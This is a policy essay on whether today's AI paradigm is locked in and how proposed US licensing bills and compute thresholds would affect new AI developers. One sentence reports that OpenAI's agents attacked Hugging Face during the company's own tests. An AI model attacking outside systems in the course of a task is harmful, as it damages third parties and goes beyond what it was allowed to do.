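Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is weaker for AI safety than for keyboards. The owner of a faster technology can charge for its speed. But most of the benefit of avoiding an AI disaster would go to people who never bought the system, so the owner of a safer AI could not recover all the money it spent on winning early adopters. They are also less confident that lock-in corrects itself in law, where nobody can profit from selling a better rule. Lock-in caused by a badly written statute might therefore last longer than lock-in caused by the market.

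### What keeps the current paradigm in place

Computer chips may be the most important source of increasing returns in AI. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Researchers had most of the components of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were slow at multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. The networks became successful only after researchers began using graphics chips designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

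Neural networks now have chips that suit them, but other ideas lack suitable hardware. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to recognize objects from unfamiliar angles. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the specialized chips that AI laboratories use. By her 2020 figures, designing a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years. A manufacturer also needs to expect at least three years of demand, so it will seldom design a chip for an idea that nobody has been able to test at scale.

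This handicap is much greater for some alternatives than for others. Scientist AI and LeCun's world models are both neural networks, so they should run well on existing chips, but a brain-like system might need quite different operations. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for transformers could hold back even modest departures from today's approach, such as language models that generate text by diffusion, a method better known from image generators.

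Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that is still in development, which gives manufacturers a market to build for. In September 2026, World Labs (2026), a company that builds AI models of physical space, announced an agreement to join the chipmaker AMD, partly to get "closer to the hardware". If the deal closes as planned by the end of 2026, developers of an alternative approach will work in the same company as chip designers, but World Labs will no longer be an independent entrant.

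Skills are harder to transfer than they seem. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj point out in *Old Moats for New Models* that the science behind large models is public, but training one also takes practical skills that people learn by trial and error inside a few companies. They compare this with the early years of genetic engineering, when newcomers had to learn from the pioneers in something like an apprenticeship. An entrant with a new paradigm would have to develop its own practical skills from nothing.

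Data and benchmarks add to the advantage. Conversations with millions of users help companies improve today's chatbots. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a similar loop in research. Once a method becomes fashionable, more people tune it, so its scores rise, and researchers take the higher scores as proof that the method was better all along. A new method with one inventor and a few months of tuning will look worse than it is. Reviewers and grant agencies often underrate new methods too, because they ask for early results. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* identifies this as a general bias towards established frameworks.

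Azoulay and colleagues also count safety and governance expertise among the assets that protect incumbents. This complicates the argument for having only a few developers, because the knowledge that makes today's approach safer also makes it harder to replace.

### Google DeepMind's case that the lead will last

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, argues that the current paradigm has a first-mover advantage in expertise and capital over any alternative likely to appear soon. Companies commit to data centers years in advance, and a different kind of AI could not use them as efficiently. The plan cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, or about 1,100-fold in total. As for expertise, the online school Coursera had 6.8 million enrollments in AI courses in 2023, and according to the plan,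 people with this training will probably contribute mostly to the paradigm they learned.

DeepMind adds that the current paradigm's success weakens the incentive to fund anything else, because investing in an unproven paradigm is riskier and takes longer to pay off than improving one that still delivers better models every year. On the other hand, DeepMind's plan notes that if frontier training keeps getting more expensive, investors have more reason to look for something cheaper. On balance, DeepMind still expects the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment.

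The company making this forecast has invested heavily in the paradigm it expects to win. But its reasons are ordinary business reasons that would apply to any incumbent, and they would be persuasive from a neutral observer too. They support the claim that alternatives will get much less money, but not necessarily too little to succeed.

DeepMind also assumes in its safety planning that the current paradigm will continue. If every incumbent does the same, nearly all new safety techniques will suit that one kind of AI, and regulators' tests may fit alternatives as badly as they did in LawZero's hypothetical permit application.

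### The money going to other approaches

Investors have put more money into unusual AI laboratories than DeepMind's argument might suggest. The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted $94.3 billion invested since 2024 in 119 "neolabs", research-led startups that mostly have no revenue, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). This total is a poor measure of investment in alternative paradigms because it includes companies that train ordinary frontier models, robotics companies, and laboratories that apply AI to science.

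The clearest departures from today's approach are among companies that build world models. LeCun, who considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), left Meta in late 2025 and now leads AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to develop world models (Tech Times, 2026, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*). Odyssey, which simulates the physical world, raised $310 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Emulate, whose founders worked on Genie at DeepMind, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*).

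Even among these, only some are rivals to the current paradigm. AMI Labs wants to replace language models, but a company that sells simulated worlds might strengthen the incumbents by selling to developers who use those worlds to train ordinary AI agents.

Other large funding rounds are harder to classify. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025, raised $1 billion in October 2026 to train AI with less data and computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). It will stay within the current paradigm if it finds a more efficient way to train the usual kind of network, but a new way of learning could take it outside. Noeri raised $110 million in November for self-improving AI, a goal that a company could pursue with standard language models (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*).

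The completed funding rounds of AMI Labs and Odyssey total $1.34 billion. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the graphics chips Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 were worth about $10 billion, more than seven times as much. A billion dollars is plenty to test an idea at several sizes, but it may be too little to build a competitor to the largest language models unless the new approach is much cheaper to scale.

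Incumbents provide some of this money. Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD took part in Odyssey's round, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Incumbents also trained some of the founders. LeCun spent about 12 years at Meta, and Emulate's founders came from DeepMind, so people who leave the big companies do take with them the craft knowledge that Azoulay and colleagues describe.

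These investors are paying for better simulation or cheaper training, which customers will buy. LawZero, whose main purpose is safety, relies on donors and governments. This fits the weakness in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, which is that owners can't charge for most of the benefits of safety. Private funding may be good evidence that the field is open to new ideas, but not that it is open to safer ones.

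Funding for an alternative does not show that it works. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 found that current world models are still brittle, meaning they fail easily. If they remain brittle after a few more years and a few billion dollars, the most likely explanation will be that they are a worse technology and that lock-in had little effect.

### Earlier upheavals and cheaper experiments

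AI has already changed its dominant paradigm once. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge and rules for a computer to apply. Neural networks later became dominant, even though symbolic AI had many of the advantages that language models have today. Hooker describes how AI students had to learn Lisp or Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks cumbersome to write. Most of the specialized AI computers built in the 1980s and early 1990s were also better suited to logic programs.

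Neural networks displaced symbolic AI slowly, and partly by luck. Hooker calls the wait "the lost decades", and it might have been longer if video games had not created a market for graphics chips. Symbolic AI also never had customers or data centers on today's scale. This history is good evidence that lock-in in AI can end without government help, but it gives little reason to expect that to happen quickly.

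AI research agents could shorten the wait. In its 2025 plan, DeepMind expected AI to speed up tasks such as programming experiments and creating datasets. Agents might also help with hardware. Unusual designs often run badly on standard chips because nobody has written efficient low-level code for their operations. Writing that code is specialist work, but a coding agent could do it in an afternoon. A team of five might then be able to test ideas that once needed fifty people.

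However, agents do not make computing power free, and incumbents have far more agents. If an agent makes every researcher ten times as productive, the paradigm with the most researchers gains most. Agents have also learned from a literature mainly about the current paradigm, so they may suggest more of the same. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* says that AI could help explore neglected frameworks but could also strengthen lock-in. Which effect is larger probably depends on what people ask the agents to do.

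The evidence suggests that today's approach is partly entrenched. An alternative that could make money can attract a billion dollars for research, but none has yet shown that it can compete at full scale. An alternative that offers mainly safety depends more on donors and governments. Because today's approach is not fully entrenched, a policy that favors a few developers could still do harm by shutting out alternatives.

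### What to measure

Four measurements would make this estimate less vague. A government could take them before it passes a law and again every year afterwards.

- **Funding share:** the fraction of AI investment that goes to alternative paradigms. The result depends heavily on the definition. Under DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm, AMI Labs probably counts as part of it and the share is close to zero. Whoever publishes a figure should list the companies behind it.
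- **Compute access:** the largest training run that an entrant could pay for or borrow within a year, as a fraction of the largest run by an incumbent. Money alone can mislead here, because an entrant with a billion dollars may still have to wait for chips.
- **Serious attempts:** the number of teams that have tested an alternative at several sizes and published results that outsiders can check. This should include teams inside incumbents, such as the one behind Genie, and it should count five startups with the same idea as one approach.
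- **Time to a competitive demonstration:** the number of years between a working prototype and a system that matches the current paradigm at something people want. Researchers first trained convolutional networks, which recognize images, with the modern method in 1989, and AlexNet proved their value in 2012, 23 years later. The transformer appeared in 2017 and led to ChatGPT in about five years. It suited chips that companies could already buy, so an alternative that runs on today's chips might also need closer to five years than to 23.

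A fall in any of these after a new law would not prove that the law caused it. Alternatives might be declining everywhere because language models keep improving. A comparison with similar countries helps to separate the law's effect from this wider trend. If serious attempts fell from ten to six in a country that introduced licensing and from ten to nine in countries that did not, the law would be responsible for about three of the four lost attempts. Even that could be an overestimate, because a team that moves abroad to avoid the law lowers one count and raises the other without changing the number of teams worldwide working on a different kind of AI.

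## Checking what licensing does to a new entrant

A licensing law can leave a country with fewer serious attempts at a new kind of AI even if officials never refuse an application. A founder who expects a long and expensive review may build an ordinary chatbot instead, or move abroad. Researchers would need years to measure that effect, but a reader can look for four of its causes in a bill's text: the cost of applying, the wait for a decision, evidence requirements that suit an incumbent's design, and opportunities for incumbents to influence the regulator.

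### The argument over licensing

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an influential case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and that its developer may not notice them until after release. Developers also can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and its abilities can spread quickly through theft, imitation or open publication. Fining a developer afterwards would be too late to prevent the worst harms. Governments might therefore require a licence to deploy the most advanced models widely, and possibly to develop them.

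Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar proposal to a Senate subcommittee that May. He said a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied within weeks with their warnings about regulatory capture, monoculture and falling training costs. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected on different grounds in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared a large model to a computer, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it for harm. He argued that if regulators demanded such a promise, nobody could release a full model to the public, and only large companies and governments would have one. Howard wanted governments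 to regulate how people use AI instead.

Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly a released model could do irreversible harm. If the harm builds up slowly, courts and regulators can respond to it, and Howard's approach is less risky. If one release could help someone start a pandemic, a government has to act before the release. A licence that covers only release does not address harm during a company's own tests, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

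Howard's comparison fits a chatbot better than it fits some of the alternatives. If a DNA machine ran only after a verifier had found a proof, its maker could promise quite a lot about what customers can do with it. A strict licence might then favor that kind of AI over language models, if the regulator knew how to judge the proof.

### The cost of applying

An application costs roughly the same to prepare whether the applicant is rich or poor. Suppose approval cost $10 million per model. An incumbent with a $5 billion budget and four new models a year would spend 0.8 percent of its budget on approvals. An entrant with $100 million that wanted to release two quite different designs would spend 20 percent. The incumbent could also reuse much of last year's paperwork, because its new models would resemble the old ones.

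Nuclear power shows how large this cost can become, though AI companies face nothing comparable today. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labor preparing an application for its first design. That reactor used ordinary water as its coolant, like nearly every commercial reactor in the United States, so most of the cost did not come from unfamiliar technology.

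To check a bill, a reader can look at what fees it sets, who pays the testers, and whether it requires approval for a company, a model or each training run. Licensing every training run would be hardest on a laboratory still trying different designs, because it would need licences to test designs it might mostly abandon.

A registration fee can be much less important than it looks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July 2026, would charge large developers enough to cover the cost of registering them, but it doesn't specify how to divide that cost among them. Even an equal split would hardly affect a company that had spent the billion dollars needed to count as large. The staff time for audits and reports would probably cost far more than the fee.

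### The wait for a decision

Ariel Stern, an economist who studies medical technology, found good evidence that the first product of a new kind waits longer for approval. Her paper *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) used about three decades of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals of high-risk medical devices to compare the first device in each new product category with those that followed. The first devices spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in review, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. By her rough estimate, the extra delay added at least 7 percent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

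Stern found that approval times had little to do with how technically novel a device was, but fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines for its category. Pioneers apparently wait longer mainly because nobody has decided what they must prove, rather than because new technology is harder to assess. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if delay is harder on companies with less money, though small firms might avoid new categories for other reasons.

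Her study covers only devices that reached approval, so it leaves out companies that gave up and may understate the burden on pioneers. But earlier studies of drugs found the opposite pattern, with early entrants getting approval faster than followers. Delays for pioneers are therefore common enough to worry about but not inevitable. AI may resemble devices more than drugs, because drug companies at least share a standard form of evidence, the clinical trial.

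A delay of 7.2 months would probably do more damage in AI than in medicine. An entrant that spends $10 million a month would need another $72 million to survive it, and incumbents might release a better model in the meantime. Incumbents would also wait for approval, but could cover their costs with revenue from existing products.

A bill may therefore set a deadline for the regulator, but its effect depends on what happens when the regulator misses it. If the developer may then release the model, an entrant can plan around the date, but an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes this problem in a proposal for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI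 had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If the model must stay off the market after a missed deadline, the public is safer, but the agency's shortage of staff delays the entrant.

Stern's result is a reason to look for a second deadline, by which the regulator must publish its criteria. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the July FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. This deadline usefully protects everyone, but officials who have six months to write criteria will probably base them on the AI they already know.

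### Evidence for somebody else's design

US nuclear regulation shows how rules written for one design can fail to fit another. Most American reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and sustain the chain reaction, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote many of its detailed rules for them. One rule requires a plant's emergency cooling system to keep the metal cladding around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit during an accident. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in the liquid that cools it, so there is no cladding to which the limit could apply.

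The developer of such a reactor could ask for an exemption or argue that some other measurement served the same purpose. Either way, it had to persuade officials that a rule did not apply before it could begin to show that its reactor was safe. A company with a light-water reactor only had to meet the numerical requirement.

The evidence from two reactor applications is mixed. The start-up Oklo applied in 2020 to build a small reactor not cooled by water, and the NRC rejected the application in January 2022 because it lacked information about possible accidents and safety systems. An incomplete application would be a good reason for rejection under any rules, though critics of the NRC regard the decision as a failure to cope with an unusual design. In December 2023, the NRC gave Kairos Power a construction permit for Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt, about two years after the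 company applied. The NRC described Hermes as the first reactor not cooled by light water that it had approved for construction in more than 50 years.

The rules are only partly to blame for those 50 years. American utilities ordered few reactors of any kind after the 1970s, and light-water designs already dominated the market for other reasons. The rules made a difficult switch more expensive, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

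In January 2019, Congress told the NRC to write rules that would work for any type of reactor, and gave it until the end of 2027. The NRC proposed the new rule, Part 53, in October 2024 and made it final in 2026. Applicants under Part 53 must show that their plants meet goals such as limits on the public's exposure to radiation, but they have more freedom to choose how to meet them than under the older rules. Applicants can still use the older rules. Part 53 is too recent to compare approval times or costs fairly between the two.

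Neutral rules are not automatically easier for newcomers. Reactor companies complained that early drafts of Part 53 were long and burdensome. A rule that sets a goal without a method also leaves applicants to work out how to prove they meet it, which may cost more than following a method that doesn't quite fit. Officials who write neutral rules also need to publish examples of acceptable proof for more than one design.

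Legislators could easily make the same mistake in an AI bill. A requirement to report how often a model refuses harmful prompts is written for chatbots, whereas a requirement to show that the public can't obtain instructions for a pathogen from the system would apply equally to a chatbot, Scientist AI or a DNA machine. The second requirement is harder to write and enforce, but a developer could meet it with a good argument. The regulator also needs someone who can understand that argument, because an official who has only tested chatbots might reject a mathematical guarantee or accept one whose assumptions are false.

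### Influence over the regulator

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without bribery. A new AI agency would need engineers, and most people who have trained a frontier model work for incumbents or used to. Incumbents can also send detailed comments on every draft rule, while a team of ten building its first product has little time to do so.

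Altman was easy to criticize in 2023 because he was asking for licences while his company led the field, but his position later changed. In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on developers without requiring a licence. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a similar shift in governments, with the federal government opposing state rules that it thought might slow the industry.

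Part of the industry then paid to prevent regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By October 2026 the fund had reported a quarter without new donations, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections.

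The companies changed their tone again in 2026. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". But the one draft that leaked from an incumbent, Anthropic's proposal, was mild. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those figures are close to the July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so they can't be the main reason safety advocates objected.

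Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker overall than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic said after the backlash that it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

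This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that licensing is simply a scheme by incumbents to keep out rivals. If strict licences were the best way to do that, we would expect OpenAI's leaders to have kept asking for them after 2023. Some of the strongest demands for binding rules now come from groups that don't sell AI. In a letter to the Senate from ARI (2026), organizations including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen asked for independent audits and for mandatory standards set by the government, "not AI companies".

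But capture can also produce weak rules. A company that expects some law to pass may prefer a mild one that it helped to write, especially if that law prevents a stricter one later. Anthropic's draft fits that explanation, though it also fits a sincere belief that stricter rules would do more harm than good. A law passed with good motives can still be captured later. Consumer groups might persuade lawmakers to create a licensing agency and then lose interest in its technical meetings, leaving those meetings to the companies it regulates.

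The text of a bill is a better guide than anyone's motives. It can specify who writes the standards, who sits on advisory panels, and how soon officials may work for companies they regulated. The July FRONTIER Act has some good protections of this kind. A private verifier must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. But a verifier could meet these requirements and still have learned everything it knows about AI from incumbents' products.

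### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None has become law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors were seeking comments in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

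| Bill | Who tests | Main power over release | Main concern for a small developer | Do the tests assume a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | Delay before its first sale | Depends on the verifiers and the regulator |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | Government standards, liability and limits on growth | Depends on the standards CAISI writes |
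| Revised FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The government can block dangerous models | Light duties, if the July text's size tiers remain | The July definitions mostly don't; verifiers propose the methods |

#### The MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, is the closest of the three bills to what Altman proposed in 2023. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, which would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Approval applies to the model, so a small developer with an advanced model would also need it unless the regulator granted an exemption. That developer would have no income from the model until the regulator approved it, so Stern's evidence is more relevant to this bill than to the other two.

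Since MONITOR relies on independent verifiers for its tests, an entrant's prospects would depend on whether any verifier understood its design. Scientist AI would need one that could assess a claim about how likely its Predictor is to be dangerous. A verifier that knew only how to test chatbots could check the system for harmful answers, but it would miss the main reason to think the design is safer.

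#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Because the evaluators would see an unusual design being built, they could judge it better than an official reading an application. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. With thirty, it would be much harder to staff, and a new laboratory might have to wait for an evaluator before it could use its own model.

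The draft would also let CAISI require developers to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", according to Hashim and colleagues. The bounds are meant to stop AI from improving faster than people can control it, but their effect on an entrant depends on where growth is measured from. Suppose incumbents score 100 on some measure of capability, an entrant's first model scores 20, and no company may improve its own score by more than 50 percent a year. The entrant would need about four years to reach the level incumbents had already reached. A limit on how far any model could go beyond the current frontier would not cause this delay.

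CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight of AI research. This is a reasonable precaution against self-improving AI, but it would affect a company with thousands of engineers less than a team of five that depends on research agents.

The draft's liability rules might favor a safer design. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A company whose AI took fewer such actions would pay less in damages, and would not have to convince a regulator that its theory was correct. But insurers have no claims record for a new kind of AI and might charge more to cover it at first.

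Most of the draft's requirements would start 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Incumbents could release several models during those 18 months. An entrant that finished its first product in the nineteenth month would face the full review with no established customers.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had the clearest protection for small developers, because its duties grew with company size. Sponsors said this would let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. The largest developers had to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. Developers in the tier below had to publish a safety plan, register with the government and pay for an annual audit.

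LawZero would fall below both tiers because its revenue and spending are too low. If it trained a model above the bill's compute threshold, it would still have to publish a report with each new release and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. These duties are much lighter than a licensing requirement, but the fines for violating them could reach $1 million a day whatever the size of the developer, which would use up LawZero's original US$30 million in a month.

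The July definitions would fit many kinds of AI because they cover models that learn from a broad set of data, produce general output and can adapt to many tasks. They would probably cover Scientist AI, but might not cover a brain-like system that learned mostly from its own experience. In that case its developer would avoid the paperwork, but the rules would also miss the kind of AI that worries Byrnes. The release report has to list the languages a model supports, "if any", so the drafters evidently had chatbots in mind but allowed for models that don't use language.

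Two other provisions could disadvantage an entrant that grew large enough for them to apply. A large developer's safety plan has to describe how it uses widely accepted industry practices, but few such practices would exist for a new kind of AI. The bill also defines protections as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An incumbent with millions of users can point to existing benefits, while an entrant with a much safer system might only have a forecast of its usefulness.

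The bill addresses changing technology mainly through its rules for verifiers, which must explain how their methods will keep up with new developments and lose their licences if those methods become obsolete. A verifier may also bring in a specialist organization for part of an assessment. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers would adapt better than fixed rules. They probably would, if enough of their customers needed new methods. But in a market with six large language-model developers and one unusual laboratory, verifiers would have little reason to develop methods for the laboratory.

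Close inspection is also risky for a company whose main asset is an idea. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complained that audits in an earlier draft could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July text allows confidentiality rules and the removal of trade secrets from published reports. These should help, but an entrant would still have reason to worry if its verifier also worked for its rivals.

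Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the November revision added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself, and made the bill a federal minimum that states can exceed. SAFE AI and MONITOR also leave room for stronger state laws. This pleases safety groups, but an entrant with three lawyers could have to comply with several sets of rules, which weakens one advantage that a federal law might have offered. The revised bill's effect on entrants also depends on whether it keeps the July tiers, which provide most of their protection.

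Of the three, FRONTIER would probably burden a new entrant least if the tiers remain, and MONITOR would expose it most to delay. SAFE AI is harder to rank because CAISI would decide so much after the law passed. This ranking covers only the burden on entrants. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three on safety and FRONTIER the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards.

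### How a licence could help an entrant

Clear rules can also help a new entrant, as the FDA's guidelines did for device makers. Without a licensing law, an AI developer faces the risk that a legislature could pass one halfway through a five-year project. Investors might prefer strict, known rules to lenient ones that could change after the next accident.

Approval can also replace a reputation. A hospital that buys an AI system from Google may assume that Google has tested it and could pay if something went wrong. It has little basis for judging a laboratory it has never heard of, even one with a better system. The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for good ones, and the good ones may disappear from the market. A certificate that hospitals trust would give them a basis for judging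 the unknown laboratory's system.

This matters more for safety than for qualities that customers already pay for. A licence that required strong evidence of safety would make safety a condition of selling anything. Incumbents might then pay LawZero for a monitor or copy its methods. Either would spread the safer approach without a new company having to outcompete them.

Buyers would learn nothing from an approval that every applicant gets, and if approval were based on chatbot tests, a worse system could get the better certificate. A developer that is exempt because it is small avoids the cost of the rules, but it can't show customers the approval that its larger rivals have. It would help if a bill let such a developer volunteer for assessment at a price it could afford.

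The first developer to volunteer would still have to help officials work out what to test, and the next company with a similar design would benefit without paying. Stern's pioneers are in roughly the same position. If the government paid for the first assessment of each new kind of AI and published the method, the pioneer would no longer bear that cost alone.

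## Checking what a compute or capability threshold covers

Most legislators who want to regulate only the most advanced AI set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A new developer can compare its estimate with the threshold in a few minutes and find out whether it will need an audit or a safety report.

### Counting the operations

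For a neural network that learns from text, the standard estimate is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a token is a word or a piece of one. To process one token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about

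6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

A regulator who doubts the developer's figures can check them against the hardware. If 26,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 100 days, the total is also about 9 × 10^25. A developer that had rented those chips for 200 days would need to explain how it used them for the other 100.

The formula is a rule of thumb that suits today's models. Many of them use only part of the network for each token, so the formula counts only that part. A brain-like learner that doesn't process tokens would need the hardware estimate instead.

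Which computation a law counts can also favor one paradigm over another. Scientist AI needs software to rewrite its training data as records of who said what. Suppose a language model with 500 billion parameters rewrote all 30 trillion tokens. Reading a token and writing one each take about two operations per parameter, so the rewriting would add 6 × 10^25 FLOP, two-thirds as much as the training. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation, which would bring the total to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. California's law counts the original training and later modifications, and does not mention preparing the data. If a law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP counted compute the European way, it could cover Scientist AI but not an ordinary chatbot of the same size.

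Guaranteed safe AI has an advantage under these laws because much of its extra computation happens after training, when the verifier checks an action, and none of the laws counts that computation.

### The thresholds in force and proposed

| Law | Training computation | Revenue or spending test | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | The European Commission |
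| California | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| Illinois | Apparently 10^26 FLOP | Apparently $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | 10^26 FLOP | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending; then $5 billion and $10 billion | The Under Secretary of Commerce |

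The EU's threshold is the lowest and most flexible. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest this presumption before the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, so the rule is partly a capability threshold.

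New York's legislature passed a test based on the cost of computing, but the state switched to a revenue test like California's before the law took effect. Revenue is convenient because companies already report it, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a lab can build a powerful model before it sells anything.

The FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending. It adds a developer's spending over 36 months to that of its affiliates, so a ten-person laboratory bought by a chipmaker would count as part of the chipmaker. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model of the required size. A start-up therefore can't wait until it has a product to work out whether the Act covers it.

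Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, describes the bill's thresholds as adjustable by rule. According to a more detailed summary of the U.S. House bill, the Under Secretary could raise them, with a review at least every two years and six months' notice of any change. A power only to raise the thresholds protects small developers as training runs grow, but it would not help if dangerous models started to need less computation.

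### Three developers

The effect of these rules is easier to see with three imaginary companies.

- **A large incumbent** trains a model with 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It has $20 billion in revenue and has spent $30 billion on AI in three years.
- **A smaller language-model company** trains the model with 500 billion parameters, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP. It has $200 million in revenue and has spent $1.2 billion.
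- **A low-compute alternative** trains a new kind of predictor with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It has no revenue and has spent $60 million.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | Systemic-risk duties | All duties | All duties, including checks by a licensed verifier |
| Smaller language-model company | Systemic-risk duties | None | None |
| Low-compute alternative | No systemic-risk duties | None | None |

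The results should be much the same in New York and Illinois as in California. In the EU, the alternative might fall under the AI Act's lighter duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation. The Commission's 2025 guidelines apply these duties to models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A system that only outputs probabilities might not be covered.

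The smaller company is close to the threshold in America. If it improves its model with reinforcement learning that takes another 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the company becomes a frontier developer. In California it would have to publish a report on the model and notify the state of serious incidents, but would avoid the heavier duties because its revenue is under $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act it would count as a large developer and would have to publish a safety plan and pay for an annual audit. Its managers might decide that the extra training wasn't worth these obligations.

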